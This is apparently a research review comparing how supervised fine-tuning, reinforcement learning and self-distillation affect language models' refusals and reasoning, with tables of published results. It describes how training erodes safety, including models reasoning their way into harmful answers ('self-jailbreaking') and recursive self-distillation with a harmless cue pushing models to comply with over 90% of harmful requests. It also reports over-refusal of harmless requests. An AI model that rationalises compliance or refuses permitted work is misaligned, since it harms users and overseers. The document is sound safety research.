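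The algebra is correct, but the theorem cannot explain why SFT did so much more damage. The proof optimises each prompt separately, as if the model kept its answers in a lookup table with one row per prompt. On a mathematics prompt every path is safe, and on a harmful request a mathematics reward is zero for every path, so the covariance is zero in both cases. Reinforcement learning on mathematics would therefore preserve the safety of such a table, but so would SFT, because it would leave the harmful rows untouched. In a real network the prompts share weights, as in the two-weight "Sure" and "Sorry" example, so training on mathematics can change the answers to harmful requests. The penalty on distance from the starting model applies only to prompts in the training set, so nothing in the objective keeps those answers from changing.

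Cho and colleagues prove that when success and safety are not independent, the safe rate on a prompt can change by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(p^*\|p_{\text{ref}})}$. The chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, is $\sum_r p^*(r)^2/p_{\text{ref}}(r) - 1$. A safe rate cannot change by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once the divergence reaches 1. Suppose the starting model solves a problem with probability $P$, and the trained model always solves it, keeping its successful paths in their original proportions. The divergence is then $1/P - 1$. At $P = 0.5$ the divergence is 1, and the bound allows a complete loss of safety. Even at $P = 0.8$ it allows a drop of 50 percentage points.

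The penalty was also very weak in practice. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the 32B model and 0.0001 for the 7B models. At 0.001, if one path succeeds one percentage point more often than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at the optimum, which can therefore be very far from the starting model. The trained models presumably never got near the optimum, since Cho and colleagues used early stopping and the 32B model's accuracy scarcely changed. The 32B model's small loss of safety is more likely due to how little it moved in training than to the theorem.

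### What else differs when the answers are long reasoning

Fine-tuning on written reasoning traces clearly damages safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* compares the share of safe answers from s1.1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a judge model and manual checks.

| Safety test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors | 97.0 | 28.0 |
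| StrongREJECT | 94.6 | 38.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Average | 82.8 | 38.3 |

Nearly all of the loss is on the two tests where the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had been strong. It was already failing often on WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests. *OpenThoughts* (2025), by OpenThinker's developers, reports the same problem in their own models. It gives OpenThinker-7B a harmfulness rate of 36.8%, which is relatively low for that family, and attributes the decline in safety from Qwen2.5 to supervised fine-tuning on reasoning.

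It is harder to say whether the distribution gap caused this, because the SFT models differ from the RLVR models in more than the source of their training text. The SFT models trained on different problems and learned to reason at length before answering. Long reasoning can weaken safety even when the weights don't change. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports a test of Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers more often with thinking mode on than off, and the difference was widest for the largest model.

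Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested how reasoning in the training data affects safety. They fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B, either complete or with the thinking removed, leaving only the final worked summary. Safety fell much more when the data included the thinking. Both versions used the same problems and the same source of solutions, so the subject matter is unlikely to have caused the drop. The trained models would justify answering harmful requests in their reasoning, for example by claiming that the material was "for educational purposes". *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes this behaviour in s1.1-7B. As the model reasoned about a request for a white supremacist website, its internal signal that the request was harmful weakened and its signal for compliance strengthened.

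This does not rule out the distribution gap as a cause. A long trace by another model contains many more words the student would not have written than a short summary does, and Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had little safety training to erode. But a model that learns to deliberate also gains a new way to reach a harmful answer, however likely it was to write the training text itself.

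Reinforcement learning may also do damage that refusal tests miss. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared finished reasoning models with ordinary assistants. Under a neutral system prompt, the assistants' continuations averaged 17.7% on an automatic toxicity scorer, compared with 31.4% for models trained with GRPO and 41.9% for those trained with SFT. The GRPO models did worst on stereotyping, giving biased answers to 14.4% of the test's statements, compared with 4.9% for the assistants and 4.5% for the SFT models.

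These are averages over models with different training histories, so they can't isolate the effect of the algorithm. One of the GRPO models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, had been through SFT on another model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. On the toxicity prompts, its KL divergence from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was 346, close to the 357 of a model trained by imitation alone. Kini and colleagues tested harmful requests only on imitation-trained models and their assistant baselines, so their study has no direct evidence about refusals after GRPO.

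### The same task learned both ways

A fairer test would start from one safety-trained model and teach it one task by both methods. *Retaining by Doing* reports such a test on three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a total. SFT trained the model on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while GRPO trained it on its own attempts. The table gives the change on the trained task and the average loss on the others, both in points.

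| Starting model | Task | Gain on the task: SFT, GRPO | Loss on other tasks: SFT, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instructions | 25.2, 18.4 | 27.8, 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Knowledge | 11.1, 14.6 | 38.5, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5, 60.4 | 36.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Instructions | 24.2, 17.0 | 5.6, 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Knowledge | 9.4, 8.4 | 14.6, 0.2 |
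| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Here the models trained with GRPO learned a great deal and lost almost nothing on average across the five other tasks in each row. Two of those tasks are safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but the paper gives only the average of the five. If both safety scores fell by ten points, the average change could be zero only if the other three scores rose by nearly seven points each. That could happen in one row, but it is unlikely in five of the six. This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning on harmless tasks preserves refusals, and publishing the separate scores would make it much stronger.

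The experiments also identify sampling text from the current model as the part of reinforcement learning that preserves other abilities. GRPO preserved them about as well without the penalty on distance from the starting model as with it, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. This is a problem for the explanation by Cho and colleagues, whose theorem depends on the penalty. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that also trains on such text, taught the models less but caused about as little forgetting.

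One further comparison is a problem for the distribution-gap explanation in its simplest form. In a condition called Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Those targets should be highly probable under the starting model, yet the damage was severe:

| Loss on other tasks, in points | Instructions | Knowledge | Countdown |
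|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, larger model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, own stored answers | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, larger model's answers | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, own stored answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Wu and colleagues found that training on a model's own correct answers did little harm to other skills. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement, since these small models trained at a rate five times higher than Wu and colleagues used. A lower rate reduced the forgetting here too, but the model then fell short on the new task. Generating new answers at the start of every epoch largely prevented the forgetting, and the models still matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT. So whether the current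 model would have written the targets seems to matter more than whether the starting model would have.

### Turning demonstrations into on-policy training

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks no program can calculate one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, instead train on-policy from example answers. Their method is abbreviated SDFT, like the rewriting method, but here the model being trained (the student) writes each answer from the prompt alone. The teacher is a copy of the model that also sees the example answer. For each word of the student's answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

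This amounts to reinforcement learning with an implied reward. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with example $c$, the reward is

$$r(y) = \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

which is high for answers that the example makes more likely. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues checked that the teacher is both good and close to the original model. It solved 100% of the problems with the examples in view, compared with 42% without them. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, whereas a model fine-tuned on the examples with ordinary SFT reached 1.26.

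The method taught new material better than SFT did. After training on articles about events from 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, against 80% for SFT, and 98% of questions that required it to combine the new facts, against 80%. It also lost much less of its general ability than with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried training on stored answers from the same teacher, which is close to the rewriting method. That beat SFT on the examples but did worse than the on-policy version on the new task.

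None of these results measure safety, because the six tests of existing abilities cover common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following, pronoun resolution and programming, and include no harmful requests. A similar method from Qin and colleagues did improve refusals, but they trained on safety data. Running the method on Dolly or Alpaca and then sending the model harmful requests would allow a direct comparison with rewriting.

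Retesting the s1.1 result with this method would be harder. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn an ordinary assistant into a model that reasons at length, because the method stays close to what the model already does. It also took about four times as long to run as SFT. At three billion parameters it did worse than SFT, because a small model learns too little from reading an example to be a useful teacher.

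## When the safety data come from elsewhere

Most of the experiments so far measured how training on harmless text affected a model's refusals. Developers of reasoning models often face the reverse problem. Learning to reason at length can weaken a model's refusals, as it did for s1.1-7B, so developers add safety training to a model that already reasons well. Its scores in mathematics and science then tend to fall, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

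The distribution gap could also explain this loss of reasoning ability. A larger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, usually writes the refusals in these datasets and the thinking before them. If training on text a model would be unlikely to write causes large changes to weights that its other abilities also use, then another model's refusals should damage its reasoning in the same way that arithmetic solutions it hadn't written damaged its refusals. Training on refusals in the model's own words should make it just as safe while damaging its reasoning less.

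Reasoning is easier to score than safety because a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. But a model can score low without having lost the ability to reason if it has started refusing mathematics problems or stopped thinking before it answers. Even a result that ruled out these explanations would only support the general mechanism, since refusals could still erode for other reasons.

### Restating another model's refusals

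*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* applies the rewriting idea to safety data, under the name DGR. The starting model is s1.1-7B, and there are three datasets of about 1,000 examples each:

- DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with a refusal. The thinking before each refusal is always the same line, "I should not answer this question!"
- STAR-1 has several paragraphs of thinking by DeepSeek-R1, which quote safety policies, followed by a short reply.
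- R1-ACT has 859 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The thinking assesses whether the request is harmful and, if it is, ends with a fixed closing statement and no reply.

s1.1-7B restates the thinking and the reply separately. Its instructions contain only the text to restate, whereas Yang and colleagues also showed the model the user's request. If a restatement runs past 5,000 tokens, or contains words such as "rephrase" that suggest the model is discussing its instructions, the researchers put the original text back. They then trained all the weights for five epochs, on either the original or the restated text, with the same settings.

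The reasoning score below is the average accuracy on four tests: graduate-level science, competition mathematics, school arithmetic and a broad multiple-choice exam. The safety score is the average share of safe responses to three lists of harmful requests. Before the safety training, s1.1-7B scored 57.8 for reasoning and 38.3 for safety.

| Safety data | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: restated text | Safety: original text | Safety: restated text |
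|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Restating the text prevented 77% of the reasoning loss on DirectRefusal, 58% on R1-ACT and 20% on STAR-1. It noticeably reduced safety only on DirectRefusal, mostly on disguised harmful requests, where the safe rate was 91.2% instead of 98.8%.

The effect is large, but the gap may not fully explain it. All 1,000 examples in DirectRefusal contain the same line of thinking, so the model can learn to write that line whatever the prompt is. After training on the original text, the model refused about half of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from none, and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Restating replaces the one fixed line with many different ones, so the recovery could come from the variety of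 the new text rather than its probability. The small recovery on STAR-1, where the thinking already varied, is consistent with this.

It also fits the distribution-gap explanation, though. s1.1 learned to reason from traces by DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the STAR-1 answers, so the original text may not have been very improbable under s1.1. Measuring the perplexity of each dataset under s1.1-7B would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers measured only how closely the trained model's solutions to mathematics problems resembled those of the starting model. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, this similarity partly measures the outcome itself, because a model that can still solve the problems will tend to write similar solutions.

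They raised the number of original DirectRefusal examples in steps from 100 to 600, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total held at 600, they raised the share of restated examples in steps from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both series include a run on 600 original examples, and the two results differ by about 13 points, so such runs can vary considerably. That difference is still well below the 37-point gain from restating.

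The result also holds for the larger s1.1-32B, where reasoning fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original DirectRefusal text and to 60.1 with the restated text. (The reasoning average for this model replaces the multiple-choice exam with 30 competition problems.)

A run with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision, is harder to interpret. Training on the restated text raised the 7B model's safety score from 38.3 to 98.7 and its reasoning score slightly. After training on the original text, the safety score was still exactly 38.3. The scores on all three lists of harmful requests, on school arithmetic and on the 12,032-question exam matched those from before training to the decimal, which suggests that this run barely changed the model. The result may therefore not show that, when training is gentle, a model learns probable refusals easily and improbable ones hardly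 at all.

Training s1.1-7B on only ten examples of original text raised its safety score to between 88.4 and 98.2, depending on the dataset. The researchers conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. However, after training on ten STAR-1 examples, the model also refused about 70% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Refusals the model writes itself

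If the knowledge is already there, the model might not need anyone else's refusals to restate. *ThinkSafe* tests a method that generates the safety data from scratch:

1. Put an instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The starting model then writes its thinking and its answer.
2. Give the starting model harmless requests without any instruction, and keep its ordinary answers.
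3. Remove every answer that Llama-Guard-3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, marks as unsafe.
4. Fine-tune on what remains, without the instruction.

The paper supports this with a lemma about the distribution gap. Take one prompt, and let $p$ be the starting model's distribution over answers. Let $\alpha$ be the total probability that it gives to answers the filter accepts. Write $p^+$ for the starting model's distribution restricted to accepted answers, so that $p^+(y) = p(y)/\alpha$ for each of them. Then for any distribution of targets $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

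$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

On accepted answers $p = \alpha\,p^+$, so $\log(r/p)$ equals $\log(r/p^+) - \log\alpha$, and averaging over $r$ proves the formula. The $-\log\alpha$ term does not depend on the developer's choice of targets, and the average of $\log(r/p^+)$ is zero only when $r = p^+$ and positive otherwise. The model's own filtered answers are therefore the closest acceptable targets.

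Suppose a model responds to a harmful request in one of four ways, with the probabilities in the first column of numbers. The other columns show possible sources of targets.

| Response | Starting model | Own answers, filtered | Own answers under the instruction, filtered | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses in one line | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Refuses and explains why | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
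| Refuses and quotes a policy | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 2.33 |

Here $\alpha$ is 0.4, so safe targets must be at least $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$ from the starting model, because they must move the 60% of probability that it gives to complying. The other model's refusals are just as safe, but they add 1.41 to this minimum because they use a style the starting model rarely chooses. The instruction adds 0.16 because it makes explanations more common.

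The lemma thus applies exactly to the harmless requests, which come without the instruction, and only approximately to the harmful ones. The paper proves a limit on how much the instruction can add. This limit depends on how unevenly the instruction changes the relative probabilities of the safe answers. The lemma also covers only the size of the gap, so experiments have to test whether a smaller gap protects reasoning.

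The researchers used the instruction because the starting model seldom refuses some requests without it. To check that it helps, they also sampled five answers per request without it and kept a request only if all five were safe. Training Qwen3-8B on these data did not make it safer. But with $\alpha = 0.4$, a request passes this filter only about one time in a hundred, so the training data consist mostly of requests the model already refuses. The researchers did not try sampling until one safe answer appeared, which would take 2.5 attempts on average and produce exactly the right targets according to the lemma.

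The table compares the method with two datasets from outside the model. SafeChain's answers come from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and the new method starts from SafeChain's requests. The harmful-answer rate is the average compliance rate on three tests, calculated here from the published scores. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refuses.

| Starting model | Safety data | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
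|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 62.6 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | STAR-1 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Own refusals | 37.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 46.6 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SafeChain | 49.6 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | STAR-1 | 30.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Own refusals | 22.5 | 2.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 29.8 | 0.8 | 74.5 |
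| Qwen3-4B | SafeChain | 41.5 | 2.0 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | STAR-1 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Own refusals | 5.8 | 2.8 | 77.2 |

Training on their own refusals made all three models much safer and lowered their reasoning scores by at most one point. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and judged the harmful-answer tests, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it rates as safe. Filtering with a different model, WildGuard, gave almost the same scores, but Llama-Guard-3 was still the judge.

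The STAR-1 results are a problem for the distribution-gap explanation. STAR-1 has much higher perplexity for Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own safety data (7.35 against 1.55), yet fine-tuning on it did not reduce that model's reasoning score. The 4B model's score did not fall either, but the 0.6B model's fell by about three points.

The training recipe probably explains much of this. These runs used LoRA on a small part of the network, at a fifth of the learning rate in the DGR experiments, where s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on the same dataset. Improbable targets seem to do damage only when the recipe is fairly aggressive, as Wu and colleagues' results with DoRA also suggested. The amount of training differed too, since STAR-1 has 1,000 examples and SafeChain has 40,000. The self-generated datasets draw on the same requests as SafeChain, which makes it the fairer comparison. The two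 smaller models lost four to five points after training on it.

A swap of safety data between two models of similar size gives clearer evidence of a mismatch between model and data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning when it trained on safety data that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had generated by the same method. Qwen's score fell to about 42, well below the DeepSeek model's own score of 54, so copying a weaker model's reasoning does not seem to explain the whole loss.

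Even text a model wrote itself can do damage if the researchers edit it. When they removed the thinking from the refusals but left it in the harmless answers, Qwen3-4B's reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 57.8. A reasoning model is unlikely to refuse without thinking first, so the drop could come from the gap between the edited text and what the model would have written. The model might also have learned that it can skip its thinking, which could also explain the DirectRefusal result for s1.1-7B.

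### Training on what the model writes now

Even a file of the model's own refusals is off-policy once training is under way. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this causes part of the safety tax. Their method, OPSA, resembles the one Qin and colleagues used to carry refusals from English into other languages. The model being trained answers each request without help. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the same answer word by word, with an instruction $c$ in front of the request, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's:

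$$L = \sum_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model being trained, $p_0$ is the frozen copy and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before word $t$. For harmful requests, the instruction demands a refusal. For harmless ones, it demands a helpful answer without warnings. The gradient on each word's score is the $p - q$ of the earlier sections, with the copy's probabilities as $q$, so the push is close to zero wherever the instruction makes no difference. On 500 harmful requests, the two sets of probabilities differed most in the first ten words and on words such as "Sure" and "Here". Ordinary SFT weights every word of a refusal equally. (In the main experiments, the loss averaged the KL divergence in both directions.)

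The method can only work if the instruction changes the copy's behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the starting model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. If a model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and the instruction makes 62 of those 80 answers safe, the flip rate is 62%. The rate can't exceed the model's original share of unsafe answers, so it is better for comparing instructions on one model than for comparing models.

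They generated 30 instructions with GPT-5.5 and selected the one with the highest flip rate. To check that the measure predicts the result of training, they trained three models with each of three instructions:

| Starting model | Flip rate, in order of increasing strength | Safety score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0, 71.3, 77.5 | 64.2, 81.9, 84.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0, 58.0, 66.3 | 78.6, 87.3, 88.4 |
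| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9.0, 35.0, 54.3 | 61.0, 70.5, 73.0 |

Fu and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between flip rate and harmfulness within each model. But with only three instructions, a perfect correlation arises by chance one time in six, and repeating the test on other models adds little evidence because the instructions came out in the same order each time. The data show that a weak instruction gives worse results than a strong one. The two strong instructions are harder to tell apart, because their safety scores differ by 1.1 to 2.5 points, about as much as the standard deviation across training sets (1.2 to 2.4 points).

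They also write that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but their detailed results contradict this. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of one set of harmless requests with the weakest instruction and about 24% with each of the stronger ones. The other two models show a similar pattern.

The main comparison trained five models on the SafeChain requests, changing all the weights. The safety score is 100 minus the average of three compliance rates and two over-refusal rates. OPSA scored higher than training on a fixed file of self-written refusals for every model, by 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B, 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B and 4.00 on average. It also preserved reasoning better:

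| Starting model | Before | SafeChain answers | Fixed self-written answers | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Averaged over the five models, reasoning fell by 4.5 points with SafeChain's answers, 3.5 with self-written answers and 0.4 with OPSA. The difference between SafeChain's answers and self-written ones was therefore about one point, and for two models SafeChain's did less damage. These results are hard to explain only by how probable the targets were for the starting model. They agree better with the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that stored answers cause forgetting and freshly generated ones mostly do not.

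However, OPSA differs from the fixed-file method in more than when the model writes its text. It trains on the copy's full probabilities instead of single sampled words, and its copy receives an instruction on harmless requests too. OPSA's advantage also varied by attack. Prefilling attacks never succeeded against two of the OPSA models, but OPSA did worse than the fixed file on three of five models against PAIR, which keeps rewriting its prompt until it succeeds.

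Another group's comparison found no advantage in reasoning over the fixed file on two Qwen3 models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, retrained several of these methods and tested them on mathematics, science and programming. Three studies now have scores for Qwen3-1.7B, each with its own tests and training settings, so only the changes along a row are comparable:

| Study | Before | STAR-1 | Fixed self-written answers | OPSA |
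|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ThinkSafe* | 64.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 | not tested |
| Fu and colleagues | 71.4 | not tested | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 62.8 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 |

Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered reasoning performance by 5.5 points in one study and did not lower it in another. Fine-tuning on self-written data lowered it by 0.5 to 3.6 points. In the study by Liu and colleagues, self-written refusals preserved more reasoning performance than STAR-1 on both Qwen3 models, but STAR-1 preserved more on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

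Liu and colleagues also found that, in OPSA-style training, about 8% of the words accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between the model and its instructed copy, and roughly half of the divergence on those words was unrelated to safety. The instruction also changes the copy's punctuation, phrasing and confidence, so there is a style gap even between a model and its own copy when their prompts differ. The copy becomes a worse guide as the answer gets longer, because it often fails to steer an answer back to safety after a long unsafe opening. When they limited answer length and trained only on words connected with refusing, about 2% of the total, Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score was 61.7 and its safety was slightly better than with OPSA.

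### Whether models learn less from unfamiliar safety data

Safety data that are improbable under a model might also improve its safety less. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, fine-tuned two models on STAR-1 and scored them from 0 to 1 on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, while that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which has a different architecture and training history, rose by only 0.02. To measure familiarity, they averaged the negative log-probability of the 60% least likely words in each STAR-1 answer, which is close to a perplexity that ignores easily predicted words. By this measure, the text was more predictable for the DeepSeek model.

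This fits the idea that models learn more from familiar data, but it compares only two models, and Granite had less to gain because it started with a higher safety score. The researchers' other results also weaken the case. SafeChain came from a DeepSeek model too, but training on it left the DeepSeek-distilled model's score unchanged at 0.37. It evidently matters what the answers say about harmful requests, not only how familiar they sound.

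Jia and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the model's own attempts at the STAR-1 requests. The DeepSeek model reached 0.78 on AttaQ, and its scores on all four reasoning tests rose slightly. Training on the STAR-1 answers had lowered two of those scores.

### Whether the new refusals survive later fine-tuning

A model that has learned to refuse may lose its refusals in later fine-tuning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether on-policy training makes refusals last longer. The teacher model was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages and adding refusals and educational texts. It keeps its refusals well under fine-tuning but is a weak model, averaging 27.4% on four tests of general ability.

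The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same design. It scored about 48% on those tests whichever safety training it received. In the on-policy version, the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied the word probabilities, and the student also trained on ordinary instruction and safety data. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K for one epoch and measured its average compliance rate on four lists of harmful requests.

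| Source of the model's safety | Compliance before GSM8K | Compliance after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SafeLM, training on the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, training on the student's text | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| SafeLM, training on the student's text | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| SafeLM itself, after ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% |

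Only on-policy training from a safety-pretrained teacher made refusals less fragile. On-policy training from an ordinary teacher left them as fragile as before, so matching the model's own distribution does not by itself make safety durable. The on-policy and off-policy runs also used opposite directions of the KL divergence, so the source of the text may not explain all of the difference between them.

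The benefit was smaller for larger models of another family. After the same fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety training. For SmolLM2, the benefit disappeared when a fifth or more of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher, so they could not test whether others pass on their safety equally well.

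## Training repeatedly on the model's own outputs with a harmless cue

Several of the experiments that made models safer used self-distillation with a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher, and gave the teacher extra context meant to make it refuse. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) instead use the current version of the model being trained as the teacher, and its extra context is a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After this training, two models that had handled every training prompt safely fulfilled more than 90% of the harmful requests in a standard test, though they had trained only on their own text. This is the strongest evidence so far that text is not safe to train on just because the model wrote it.

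### How the loop works

In the off-policy version, the model writes with the cue in view and then learns to write the same way without it:

1. The model reads a request $x$ followed by the cue $f$, and writes an answer $y$.
2. It reads the request again without the cue. Training moves its probabilities for each word of $y$ towards the ones it had with the cue in view.
3. The updated model takes the next request, writes the next answer and acts as the next teacher.

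Write $p_\theta$ for the model being trained and $\bar p$ for a copy with the same current weights, which training treats as fixed for that one step. Apart from scaling, the loss is

$$L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar p(\cdot \mid x, f)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In the on-policy version, the model answers without any cue. The copy then reads the request, the finished answer and the cue, as if a user had replied "Excellent", and predicts the same answer again word by word. Training moves the model towards those predictions:

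$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot \mid x, y, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

The two versions therefore differ in who writes the text, what the copy reads, and the direction of the KL divergence.

In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful prompts about weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm, including two jailbreak attempts. Before training, Qwen3 14B refused 19 of them in a few sentences and answered the other, about improvised weapons, with a cautious lecture. Phi-4 14B more often steered the user elsewhere, for example by offering to help with a baking soda volcano instead of a bomb. Training updated all the weights once per prompt, so each epoch had 20 updates.

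They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench and on StrongREJECT, which scores how much real help a harmful answer gives. They generated the test answers with three random seeds.

### What happened to the refusals

Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised Qwen3 14B's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. This took six epochs (120 updates) for Qwen3 and four epochs (80 updates) for Phi-4. Qi and colleagues had damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety about as much, but with openly harmful examples.

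On-policy training raised compliance less. The reported models were trained for 50 epochs for Qwen3 and 30 for Phi-4, at lower learning rates. The cue "I like Owls" also raised compliance, so the cue doesn't have to praise the answer.

"Excellent" is odd to say before an answer exists, so the researchers also tested more realistic feedback. A frozen Qwen3 8B played a polite user, either an engaged learner or a practical reader. In the on-policy runs it made a brief positive remark about each answer, and in the off-policy runs it stated a preference beforehand, such as for clear explanations. Its instructions were to accept refusals and never ask for an exception. Compliance still rose, to 64% and 55%. The researchers point out that this simulated user also praises unsafe answers once the model starts giving them, so the feedback can't correct drift.

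Four controls narrow down the cause:

- Ordinary SFT on the 20 answers that the starting model wrote with the cue in view did not raise compliance, and lowered it slightly.
- The off-policy loop with the teacher frozen at its starting weights did not raise it either.
- Putting the cue in the starting model's context, with no training at all, left the model as safe as before or safer.
- With "Do not help with my request" as the cue, the loop did not make the models misaligned.

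The frozen-teacher control fixed both the teacher's weights and the 20 answers used for distillation. Testing a frozen teacher that wrote new answers in every epoch would show whether the damage requires changes to the teacher's weights or only fresh text. Experiments by Qin and colleagues and Fu and colleagues suggest that the weights must change, since models became safer when frozen copies scored fresh text. However, those copies also had safety instructions.

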